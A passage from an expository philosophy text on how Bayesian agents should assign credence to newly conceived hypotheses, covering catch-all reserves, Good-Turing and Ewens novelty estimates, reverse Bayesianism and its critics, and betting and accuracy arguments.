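In return, the inspector gives up knowing how probable anything is. Her credence of 0.9997 in contaminated strips is conditional on one of her three hypotheses being true. If "something else" has a posterior of 0.9, her actual credence in contaminated strips is about 0.1. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their theory covers only conditional belief. Conditional belief may be enough for choosing between scientific theories, which Wesley Salmon, following Thomas Kuhn, regarded as always comparative. But calculating expected utility requires more, so an inspector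 deciding whether to close the restaurant will need some opinion about τ.

The figure of 3,125 also depends on equal priors. If she had initially thought contaminated strips ten thousand times less likely than an unclean kitchen, the unclean kitchen would still be favoured by about 3 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest setting the new prior from base rates, such as how often strips turn out to be faulty. This is good advice for food inspectors, but a new theory of gravity has no obvious base rate. It is also unclear whether the catch-all contributes much to the comparison. Romanovskiy points out that Richard Bradley analysed the same example without a catch-all and, using somewhat different assumptions, also favoured contaminated strips, by 20 to 1.

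### The refinement view

A bolder defence of the catch-all comes from de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She argues that Bayesians don't have to add a catch-all to prepare for future surprises, because they are committed to one already. Her example is someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. The argument has three premises:

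1. A rational person's credences form a probability function, so if she has a credence in a proposition, she also has one in its negation.
2. The space of possibilities, which as a whole has credence 1, contains everything that is possible, whether or not she has thought of it.
3. A book could be something other than a novel or poems.

It follows that she has a credence in "neither a novel nor poems", which is the catch-all. When she hears of short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". She does the same when she realises that poems can be in prose or in verse. In both cases she learns to tell apart possibilities she had lumped together. De Canson calls this the refinement view, and if she is right, awareness growth is always refinement and never expansion.

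She also answers the objection that a catch-all is too obscure to have a probability. As she reconstructs it, people can't say what a catch-all contains, so they can't tell how the evidence bears on it, so they can't give it a probability. She thinks people can sometimes tell how the evidence bears on a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect neither a novel nor poems, even without being able to say what else there is. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can likewise be confident that the current ones are false. Some ordinary propositions are harder to judge than these. For example, someone with no training in physics may have heard the names of two rival theories without knowing what either one says. Refusing to give probabilities to obscure propositions would therefore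 exclude many propositions besides the catch-all.

De Canson seems to be right that the catch-all differs from other propositions only in degree. But her examples show only how someone might set a credence for the catch-all as a whole. Knowing a friend's taste in books doesn't tell the recipient how much of her credence in "neither" should go to short stories when she first hears of them. De Canson distinguishes describing awareness growth from stating the norms that govern it, and her defence concerns the description. Orthodox Bayesianism can describe Maya's move from 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.15, but it doesn't provide a reason to choose those numbers.

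Critics can resist the first two premises. The first is demanding, since many people never think "none of these", as the restaurant example suggests. De Canson can reply that it is a standard of rationality that people may fall short of. The hardest case for her is someone who is convinced that a book must necessarily be either a novel or poems, and so has no "neither" possibility to split. De Canson treats this as an example of the familiar problem of logical omniscience, which is that Bayesian theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth. She concludes that awareness growth creates no new difficulty for orthodoxy. Even so, someone who discovers short stories in this way still needs a credence for them, and the refinement view provides no way to decide which other credences to lower.

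Most of de Canson's opponents reject the second premise. Steele and Stefánsson, for instance, let the space of possibilities cover only what a person is aware of. Romanovskiy, replying to an earlier version of de Canson's view, argues that a credence of 1 in three restaurants taken together can be a provisional assumption for one inquiry, which a person may revise by adding a fourth to her list when she thinks of one. Much of this dispute is about how to describe Maya before she has the new idea, and neither side derives the 0.2 or the 0.05 from anything more basic.

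### Estimating the chance of novelty

One way to choose the size of a reserve is to look at how often surprises have happened before. Suppose Maya has a record of what happened to each of 20 missing parcels.

| Explanation | Number of parcels |
|---|---|
| Late courier | 12 |
| Theft | 4 |
| Wrong address | 2 |
| Helpful neighbour | 1 |
| Recycling bin | 1 |

We can estimate the probability that the next missing parcel will have an explanation that isn't in the table by dividing the number of explanations seen exactly once by the number of observations. Here that gives 2/20, or 0.1. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

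To see why this works, suppose that one of the 20 parcels, chosen at random, was the last to go missing. Its explanation would have been new to Maya only if it appears nowhere else in her record, which is true of 2 of the 20. If the cases are independent and the underlying probabilities don't change, the Good-Turing estimate is correct on average for the chance, after 19 parcels, that the next one would have a new explanation.

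For any single record, though, the estimate can be far off. If the neighbour and the bin had each come up twice, the estimate would be zero, and Maya would again have no credence left for new explanations. If all 20 parcels had gone missing in different ways, the estimate would be 1, and she would be certain that none of those explanations would ever come up again.

A second family of rules avoids these extremes. Imagine an urn that contains one black ball of weight θ. Each time Maya draws the black ball, she puts it back along with a ball of a new colour, of weight 1. Each time she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back along with another of the same colour. The colours stand for kinds of explanation, and the black ball stands for novelty. After n draws the coloured balls weigh n in total, so

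chance that the next kind is new = θ / (n + θ)

In 1838 Augustus De Morgan proposed this rule with θ equal to 1, and in 1972 Warren Ewens introduced the general version into population genetics.

Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) explains what someone must assume to use such a rule. Before the first draw, she has no names for the kinds, so she can describe only the pattern of repeats. The main assumption, called partition exchangeability, is that the order of the repeats doesn't matter. For example, seeing one kind twice and then a new kind is as probable as seeing one kind once and then a new kind twice.

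The statistician Sandy Zabell added two more conditions. The chance of novelty may depend only on the number of draws and the number of kinds seen so far, and the chance of a known kind may depend only on the number of draws and how often that kind has come up. If no pattern of repeats is impossible, the rule must then take this form:

chance of a new kind = (αk + θ) / (n + θ)

chance of a kind already seen m times = (m − α) / (n + θ)

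Here k is the number of kinds seen so far, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. Setting α to 0 gives the simpler rule. The higher α is, the more the kinds already seen raise the probability of another new one. The table shows how the estimates differ for three possible records of 20 parcels.

| Rule | Maya's record (5 kinds) | All late (1 kind) | All different (20 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
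| θ = 1, α = 0 (De Morgan) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| θ = 2, α = 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| θ = 1, α = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

If α is 0 and θ is fixed in advance, someone whose parcels have gone missing in 20 different ways expects a surprise no more than someone whose parcels were always late. That seems wrong, and Maya can avoid it by choosing θ to fit her record. The expected number of kinds in 20 draws is 3.6 when θ is 1 and 5.3 when θ is 2. Her five kinds therefore fit a θ of about 1.8, which puts the chance of a new kind at about 0.08, a little below the Good-Turing estimate.

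Schipper shows how to find a person's θ from her choices. After the first observation, she is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the second is of a new kind. If α is 0 and she values money linearly, the price she puts on the ticket should equal θ/(1 + θ). A price of 50 cents means her θ is 1, and 80 cents means it is 4. This gives θ a clear meaning as an opinion that someone can hold before she has seen much. But a person whose θ is 1 and one whose θ is 4 both satisfy all of Schipper's conditions, so the conditions don't determine how much novelty to expect.

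All these methods work best when similar cases keep recurring and someone eventually finds out what happened in each. Missing parcels on Maya's street may meet these conditions, at least until the courier changes, but it is less clear that theories of gravity do. Schipper hopes the rules will help people think about inventions that could devastate civilisation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared to balls drawn from an urn. However, Schipper notes that written history is short and offers limited data on human creativity.

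### Choosing when a surprise is possible

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) examines how the chance of a surprise should affect what people do. It models an agent who is unsure which causal model of the world is true and learns from the effects of her actions. One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before.

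In the basic version of the model, the governor is certain that the truth is among the causal models he has in mind, so he gives no weight to the chance of a result that none of them can explain. In the extended version, he knows that he may have missed something. He gives each action a probability ξ of leading to a surprise, and he gives a single value, v\*, to whatever he would then learn. The value of an action is

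ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value according to the models he knows)

In the cobra example, the governor expects a utility of −1 if he offers the bounty and −2 if he doesn't, but the bounty actually brings him −5. Suppose he ignores later periods, sets v\* at −5, and sees no chance of a surprise if he does nothing. His expected utility from the bounty is then −1 − 4ξ, so he should drop the plan if he puts the chance of a surprise above 0.25, even if he has never imagined a snake farm.

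Halpern and colleagues treat both ξ and v\* as the agent's own judgements. They allow ξ to change with experience but don't specify how, or say where either number should come from. Choosing v\* is especially hard, because one number has to cover both disasters and welcome discoveries that the agent can't describe. If the governor set it at −5 million instead of −5, a chance of surprise of about one in five million would be enough to make him drop the bounty.

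### The share of a single newcomer

The governor's ξ is the chance of a surprise of any kind, and Maya's 0.1 is the chance that her next missing parcel will have some explanation she hasn't seen before. Suppose she then thinks that the delivery van may have caught fire, customs may be holding the parcel, or a heron may have taken it. She could give the fire 0.03, customs 0.04 and the heron one in a billion, or she could give each of them 0.0001. Any division fits her record equally well as long as the total is no more than 0.1, because none of these things happened to any of the 20 parcels.

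More data of the same kind would give Maya a better estimate of the total probability of unseen explanations, but wouldn't tell her how to divide it among them. Schipper says that beliefs in his model concern whether something new occurs, not what it is like. The rules treat kinds that have not yet appeared as interchangeable, so they can't give a van fire and a heron different probabilities. Maya can't divide the total equally either, because she doesn't know how many unseen explanations there are, and if there are infinitely many, an equal share of 0.1 is zero.

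The reserve does set an upper limit. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a meeting with a stranger involves something completely new to her. A stranger then tells her that he has powers unlike anything she has ever heard of. Before she considers any evidence for his claim, her credence in it should be at most 1 in 100. That limit allows both 1 in a thousand and 1 in a trillion trillion. If she maximises expected utility, there are rewards he could promise in return for her wallet that she would accept at the higher credence but refuse at the lower one.

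## Keeping the old ratios when a new hypothesis arrives

When Maya first thought of the helpful neighbour on Wednesday, she had a credence of 0.6 in a courier delay and 0.4 in theft. Suppose she gives the new explanation 0.10. The other two have to give up 0.10 between them. The thought of a kind neighbour doesn't seem to favour either one over the other, so she takes a tenth of each. That leaves 0.54 for delay and 0.36 for theft, so delay is still one and a half times as probable as theft.

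Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, made this a general rule for growing awareness, and Richard Bradley defended a broader version in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). If A and B are old hypotheses that exclude each other, and each had a credence above zero, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the credence before the new idea and P⁺ the credence after it. When the old hypotheses had all the probability between them and the newcomer excludes them, there is only one way to keep every ratio. If the newcomer gets n, Maya multiplies each old credence by 1 − n:

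delay: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

theft: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The name comes from running the calculation backwards, since conditionalizing Maya's new credences on "delay or theft" gives back her old ones. If the neighbour tells her that he doesn't have the parcel, she divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 and gets 0.6 and 0.4 again.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule by assuming that a person's preferences, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true, stay the same when a new one is added. Before Wednesday, Maya thought $60 was a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the courier is late. Afterwards she should still think $60 is fair, provided the seller promises a refund if the neighbour has the parcel.

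Bradley also applied the rule to refinement. Mahtani explains in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) that Bradley thought someone who splits an old possibility should keep the same total credence in it, because discovering that one's categories were too coarse is no reason to change one's mind about them.

### What the rule leaves open

Maya chose 0.10 for the neighbour without giving a reason, and the rule would have worked as well with any other number. In the last column below, she waits for the parcel instead of ordering a replacement, and she assumes the neighbour would bring it round before Saturday.

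| Credence in neighbour | Late courier | Theft | Expected utility of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5994 | 0.3996 | −39.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | −36 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −20 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −4 |

The ratio of delay to theft is 3 to 2 in every row. A replacement costs her 30 units, so she should order one in the first two rows and wait in the other two. Her best choice changes when the probability of the neighbour explanation reaches 0.25, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine whether that probability should be above or below 0.25.

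Karni and Vierø acknowledged that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events" (quoted in Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*). The rule also doesn't narrow the range of credences she could give to the stranger's claim of unheard-of powers.

### Adding independence

Chakravarty and colleagues ask what else a person would need to know for the rule to fix all her new credences. They work with Karni and Vierø's model, in which a possibility specifies what would happen under every available act. Suppose Maya can have parcels left on her doorstep or sent to a shop. She thinks a doorstep parcel has a 0.1 chance of going missing and that the shop never loses anything. That gives her two possibilities, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Then she discovers that the shop loses 5% of its parcels.

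| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Shop safe, doorstep loses it | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Shop loses it, doorstep safe | 0 | 0.045 |
| Both lose it | 0 | 0.005 |

Under reverse Bayesianism, 0.9 and 0.1 must share 0.95 in their old proportions, which gives the first two numbers but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.05. Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption they call act independence, that what would happen under one act is statistically independent of what would happen under another. Maya then divides the 0.05 in a 9 to 1 ratio as well. The probabilities in the last two rows rise from zero, which can't happen under conditionalization. The model allows it because discovering that an act can have a certain result counts as a growth in awareness.

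Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that groundwater contamination from fracking is independent of explosions from imported liquefied gas. They contrast this with the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, which both depend on how common the virus is. In Maya's case, one careless van driver might serve both the shop and the doorstep, so she would also need to know how strongly the two kinds of loss are correlated.

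But the 0.05 comes from outside the theory. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that a person learns the probability of the new result when she discovers that it is possible. That may be realistic when a newspaper reports a new side effect along with its frequency. When someone has only thought of a new possibility, act independence shows how to spread a probability across the finer possibilities but doesn't supply that probability.

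### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani's objection to reverse Bayesianism starts with a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is a tenant, her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that the flat may have another tenant.

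"Bob" and "a tenant" had equal credences, so they must stay equal if their ratio is kept. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the other tenant gets zero. Applying the rule only to hypotheses that exclude each other, as in the formula above, doesn't help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and must stay equal, so each stays at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, and the other tenant again gets zero.

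The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to the people and let the credence in "a tenant" change as needed. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob fall to 0.4 each and "a tenant" rises to 0.6. Mahtani agrees that this is the right answer, but gives a second example in which the remedy fails. Someone about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives 0.5 each to heads, tails and the lion. Then she realises that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

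| Singer | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.2 is only for illustration. If she treated the coin as the guest treated the singers, she would give 0.4 to heads and 0.6 to tails, and the engraving would have led her to believe that a fair coin favours tails.

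Mahtani also tested a restriction that Steele and Stefánsson had suggested, under which the ratio between two hypotheses must stay the same only if the new hypothesis is irrelevant to the comparison. A new hypothesis is irrelevant if it excludes both of the others. This gives the right result for the singers. However, Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the credences in heads and the lion must stay equal, and tails again becomes more probable than heads.

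The two examples have the same logical structure and the same starting credences, yet the sensible responses differ. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right result in both. This seems correct for any restriction that depends only on the old credences and on which hypotheses are mutually exclusive. People get the coin example right because they know that engravings don't affect how coins land, and the table doesn't include that knowledge.

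Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the guest learns that the flat has another tenant. She will be mildly surprised if this is her first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if she knows the flat well and her friends have never mentioned anyone else. The guest's conscious credences were the same in both cases, so Mahtani thinks something else in her state of mind must explain the difference, perhaps a credence she had all along without noticing, or some looser disposition.

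This suggests that Maya could find the missing number by asking how surprised she would have been to learn that the neighbour had her parcel. That is a sensible question to ask about neighbours and flatmates, because she has years of half-noticed experience of them. But Mahtani doesn't extend her account to radically new concepts, and a person would hardly be more surprised by a one-in-a-trillion event than by a one-in-a-billion event.

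### New ideas about old evidence

In Mahtani's examples, the trouble arises because two descriptions stop being equivalent. Steele and Stefánsson describe cases in which a new idea changes how strongly the evidence supports the old hypotheses. In one, a man's partner says she has to work late, and that evening he sees her go into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday.

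Steele and Stefánsson tell the story without numbers, but some make it easier to see what happens. Suppose his prior for an affair was 0.05 and his prior for friendship 0.95. He thinks a secret visit has a probability of 0.5 if there is an affair. If they are only friends, he can't think why she would lie, so he puts it at 0.005. The odds of an affair against friendship become

(0.05 × 0.5) : (0.95 × 0.005) = 0.025 : 0.00475, or about 5 to 1

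Once he thinks of the party, he realises that friends sometimes have innocent reasons for secrecy. If he raises the probability of such a visit between friends to 0.03, the odds become 0.025 to 0.0285, or slightly worse than even. He has seen nothing new, yet the ratio has changed by a factor of six, and he doesn't seem irrational.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that he was reasoning badly before. Steele and Stefánsson answer that he had most of what he needed for the better inference, but the new idea supplied a necessary link. A defender can also reply that the meaning of "friends" changed once it included friends who plan parties, so no single hypothesis changed its ratio to another. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as an ad hoc way to save the rule, and one that would make it much less useful. If every interesting change in credence counts as a change of meaning, a person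 can never apply the rule to the hypotheses she cares about.

Refinement can have the same effect. The woman deciding whether to see a foreign film might give thrillers and comedies 0.5 each. When she realises that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, she remembers that the cinema's owner has simple tastes and gives easy dialogue 0.8. If she thinks that 70% of films with easy dialogue and 20% of films with difficult dialogue are thrillers, her credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which changes the ratio of thriller to comedy from 1:1 to 3:2. Under Bradley's principle, finer categories give no reason to change one's mind about coarser ones. The principle fails here because the new category connects the type of film with something she already knew about the owner.

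Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which keeps the old credences only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Suppose nineteenth-century physicists gave 0.05 to the hypothesis that all observers measure the same speed of light. They then hear of special relativity, which entails this hypothesis, and give the new theory 0.5. Their credence in the hypothesis rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.525, but on the supposition that one of the older theories is true it is still 0.05. This seems right. In cases of refinement, however, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the weaker rule requires all the old credences to stay the same. The film example therefore counts against it too. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person can violate it in cases of expansion.

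They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds when a new idea is irrelevant to the comparison between two old hypotheses. That is plausible, but the person has to judge whether the new idea is relevant before she can use the rule.

### Repairs

Karni and Vierø designed their rule for fully specific, mutually exclusive possibilities. A list of such possibilities would not include both "Tenant" and "Bob", so Mahtani's guest poses no problem for the rule. But Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that even this version is too strict. Someone who knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics gives probability 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, since she has no idea how common any of them is. This raises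 "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2 and changes its ratio to "conservative" from 1:1 to 2:1.

This example is less convincing than the coin. If she next heard that conservatives come in five varieties, the same reasoning would lead her to think Jan is probably a conservative, so her opinion of Jan would depend on which group's varieties she had heard about. Pettigrew claims only that the equal division is permissible, and he points out that political categories have no natural hierarchy she must respect.

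Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, a person works out how her new set of possibilities relates to the old one, including which propositions have stayed the same. In belief extension, she assigns credences, and a reformulated reverse Bayesianism applies only at this stage. Roussos proposes that she should be conservative in the first stage too, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the new idea hasn't disturbed. The guest at Bob's flat had reasoned about which person was singing, so she can keep the existing people and add another. The person watching the coin had reasoned about two sides, so she can keep both sides and divide one of them into finer possibilities.

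This proposal explains the difference between the examples better than a restriction on ratios does. It also means that most of the reasoning happens in the first stage, which depends a good deal on the person's judgement. Roussos calls the proposal partial and specifies the conservative requirement only for a special case.

New ideas often arrive together with evidence, and Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* separates the two. A patient knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C, with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests rule out the second. He could not have conditionalized on this in advance, because he had never heard of the variants. Under the rule Piermont calls extended Bayesianism, the patient proceeds in two steps:

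1. He extends his old credences to the new possibilities without changing any totals. For example, he divides the 1/4 for C into 1/8 for each variant.
2. He conditionalizes on the evidence. Removing the second variant leaves 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which he rescales to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

A is still twice as probable as B, but C has become less probable relative to both. Under this rule, one old possibility can become less probable relative to another only if the evidence contradicts part of it. The rule doesn't determine how to divide the credence in C in the first step. Depending on the division, the patient's final credence in C can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and his credence in A anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

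The constraint almost disappears when the evidence rules out part of every old possibility but none of them entirely. If a friend tells the filmgoer that tonight's dialogue is easy to follow, this rules out some thrillers and some comedies but doesn't settle which type of film it is. She may then adopt almost any credences in the two, as long as anything that had zero credence stays at zero. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and regards this freedom as appropriate. But if no one tells her anything, and she only realises that dialogue can be easy or difficult, his rule requires her to leave thrillers and comedies at 0.5 each. To justify her move to 0.60, she would have to count what she already knew about the owner as new evidence.

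Steele and Stefánsson object to repairs of this kind. If growth in awareness always preserves the ratios and a separate learning event then changes them, a defender of the repair has to say what the person learned in the second step. The answer is obvious for the patient, whose doctor told him something, but less obvious in the surprise party case, where the friend only mentioned a possibility. Mahtani adds that if the new hypothesis gets probability zero in the first step, conditionalization can't raise it in the second.

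Karni, together with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), relaxed the original model in a different direction, by letting a discovery rule out some possibilities that a person had taken seriously. Another option is to use second-order beliefs, which are credences about which set of ordinary credences to trust. Suppose Maya is undecided between two views of her street:

| | Late courier | Theft |
|---|---|---|
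| Honest street | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dishonest street | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With equal weight on both views, she gives delay her usual 0.6 and theft 0.4. When she thinks of the neighbour, she gives him 0.10 on either view and scales down the rest in proportion, so each view separately obeys reverse Bayesianism. But thinking about helpful neighbours may also lead her to trust the street more. If she moves the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, delay becomes 0.63 and theft 0.27, and the ratio of delay to theft rises from 3:2 to 7:3. This shows how old ratios can shift when a new hypothesis arrives, but leaves open how far the weights should move.

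### Extending the arguments for conditionalization

Arguments about avoiding losses and getting closer to the truth support conditionalization, and they might also yield a rule for new hypotheses. Pettigrew tested whether six of them do. They form three pairs, each with one argument about practical value and one about the accuracy of beliefs, and the two arguments in each pair lead to the same result.

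| Idea behind the argument | Result for refinement | Result for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to update in the way that has the highest expected value | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Avoid combinations of present and planned credences that are sure to do worse than others | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Adopt the new credences that have the highest expected value by the old ones | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

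Anything Goes does not constrain the new credences. Conservatism requires a person to keep every old credence. The Weak Reflection Principle requires her present credences to be a weighted average of those she might have later.

**Expected value of a plan.** Peter Brown showed in 1976 that planning to conditionalize always has the highest expected utility. On Monday, before her neighbour spoke, Maya could have planned to order a replacement if the neighbour had lost a package and to wait otherwise. By her Monday credences, that plan has an expected utility of −8.5, compared with −10 for ignoring the news. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a parallel argument about accuracy.

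Neither argument carries over easily. Maya can't plan what to do if she thinks of a helpful neighbour, because in making the plan she would already have thought of him. Pettigrew suggests that a plan might be a disposition she is unaware of, or just a device for judging her afterwards. Even then, she can calculate a plan's expected value only if she knows what she would do under it in each possibility on her list. Her four combinations of theft or delay with the neighbour's news were enough for that on Monday, but they don't specify which new ideas will occur to her. She therefore can't do the calculation, and the argument doesn't rule out any response.

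One could calculate on her behalf, using an enlarged set of credences that agrees with her old ones wherever they overlap, and this leads to Conservatism. Pettigrew replies that this argument begs the question, because the dispute is over whether her old credences should still guide her once she has had the new idea.

**Avoiding a sure loss.** David Lewis's argument for conditionalization concerns bets made at different times. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.4 in theft but is disposed to move to either 0.2 or 0.3, whatever new idea she has. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if a thief took the parcel, then buy it back for $20 or $30, so she loses at least $10. She can avoid this only if 0.4 lies between the lowest and highest credences she might adopt. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew have given a version of the argument about accuracy.

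Pettigrew calls the resulting principle "slightly toothless". Suppose someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She plans to lower her credence in the left to 5/12 if she later divides the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she instead divides the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change has any apparent reason behind it, but the two average out to 1/2, so the plan satisfies the principle. The principle is even easier to satisfy if she might have no new idea and would then keep her present credences, because the weighted average can put all its weight on that case. An observer who sees only how she responded to one idea can always suppose that she would have responded to a different idea in a way that balanced it.

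Dmitri Gallow's 2019 argument compares possible new credences directly, using the old credences to calculate the expected accuracy of each. One can penalize a credence by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If someone's credence that Jan is a liberal is 1/3, she expects a penalty of about 0.22 from staying at 1/3 and 0.25 from moving to 1/2. If evidence ruled out some of the possibilities, her best choice would be to conditionalize. But if she has only learned that liberals come in two kinds, she has ruled nothing out, so she should stay at 1/3. The same reasoning works with practical value in place of accuracy.

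The argument can't be applied to a case of expansion. Suppose she thinks for the first time that Jan might be a leftist, and so not a liberal, centrist or conservative. Her old credences don't cover that possibility, so she can't use them to calculate an expected score.

She does have a reason to change them, though. If she keeps a credence of 1/3 in each of the three old positions, she will pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per position, that pay £3 if Jan holds the position named on the ticket. She breaks even if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. Kemeny and Shimony used the same kind of argument for regularity. It implies that she should lower her total credence in the old positions, but it doesn't determine by how much, or which of them she should lower most.

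### When old credences stop counting

Only Gallow's argument and its practical counterpart do much to limit how a person may respond to a new idea, and both depend on the assumption that she still has reason to rely on her old credences. Pettigrew questions that assumption because he holds that the same evidence can permit more than one set of credences. If so, her own credences have authority for her only because they are how she sees the world, and she may stop seeing it that way. Grief or illness can change how she sees it, as can hearing for the first time that a demon might be deceiving her about everything, or that the world might have begun five minutes ago.

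Most new ideas call far fewer credences into question. Someone who realises that Jan may be a leftist will reconsider her views on Jan's politics but not her estimate of how many white rhinos remain in the wild. Pettigrew thinks that a person should typically stop relying on her old credences when she sees that she would have started with different ones had she known of the new possibility. She can then work out what those starting credences would have been and conditionalize them on all her evidence. The food inspector who wondered about contaminated test strips did much the same.

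One might object that this lets people change their minds for no reason. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.3 and an hour later, with no new evidence, gives it 0.7. Whether or not it rains, her squared errors add up to 0.58, which is worse than the 0.50 she would have got by saying 0.5 both times. Pettigrew replies that by the time she moves to 0.7, she can no longer change her earlier credence. Staying at 0.3 would be more accurate than moving if tomorrow is dry and less accurate if it rains, so the comparison gives her no reason to stay.

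He concludes that new ideas constrain credences less rigorously than new evidence does. He thinks we can describe when people tend to stop relying on their old credences, but that there is no norm for when they should. This is easy to accept about Jan's politics, but harder when someone hears an alarming story from a stranger, abandons her previous view of the world, and adopts a new credence that makes handing over her wallet look wise. If she is consistent afterwards, none of the six arguments shows that she made a mistake.

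People who believe that any body of evidence permits only one set of credences avoid this problem. They can ignore what Maya believed on Tuesday and ask what her evidence supports now that she has three explanations. Pettigrew mentions one such view, on which Maya should be as uncommitted as her evidence allows. But people who hold these views need to show how the evidence determines a number.

### Expecting to become more aware

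Steele and Stefánsson also propose a principle, Awareness Reflection, for people who expect to become aware of new hypotheses. If someone predicts that her awareness will grow and nothing else about her will change, her present credence in any proposition should equal the credence she expects to have later. They argue that her later self will be just as rational and well informed, and aware of more, so she has no reason to disagree with it.

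In an example illustrating Awareness Reflection, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some other kind of weather 0.2, and she expects to find out soon what the other kind might be. She thinks it equally likely that she will then give sunshine 0.6 and cloud 0.2, or the reverse. Her expected future probability for each is 0.4, the same as her current one, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is also certain that the ratio between sunshine and cloud will change from 1 to 1 to either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, which reverse Bayesianism forbids. Awareness Reflection is therefore weaker than a plan to keep all the old ratios.

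Steele and Stefánsson support it with a betting argument, adapted from one that Bas van Fraassen gave for new evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that becoming more aware will leave her with a credence of 0.3 in sunshine. Call this event Q. On the supposition that Q happens, her present credence in sunshine is 0.5, when by the principle it should be 0.3. A bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she now considers fair:

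| Ticket | Price | If Q doesn't happen | If Q happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if Q happens and it is sunny | $25 | $0 | $100 if sunny |
| $50 if Q doesn't happen | $25 | $50 | $0 |
| $20 if Q happens | $10 | $0 | $20 |

She has paid $60. If Q doesn't happen, she gets back $50. If Q happens, she collects $20, and the bookmaker then offers her $30 for a promise to pay him $100 if it is sunny. Her credence that it will be sunny is now 0.3, so she accepts. The $100 she may owe him cancels the $100 she may win on the first ticket, which leaves her with $50. She loses $10 in either case.

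The argument requires an agent to have definite credences about her future credences, and to be sure that nothing will impair her judgement in the meantime. Steele and Stefánsson mention drugs, and experiences that might change her whole outlook. So the principle may not apply to someone who expects a new idea to make her stop relying on her old credences altogether, as Pettigrew describes.

Awareness Reflection limits how much credence Maya can reserve for "something else". If she reserves 0.2 but expects to raise that figure to 0.3 once she knows what the alternatives are, she should raise it now. The principle doesn't help her divide the reserve among particular alternatives, because it applies only to propositions she can already express, and she has no present credence in the stranger's claim to compare with a later one. She could follow Pettigrew's suggestion and ask what credence she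 would have given the claim at the outset, had she known of it then. To answer, she would need to judge the claim by some feature of its own, such as its complexity.

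## Deriving a prior from the complexity of the hypothesis

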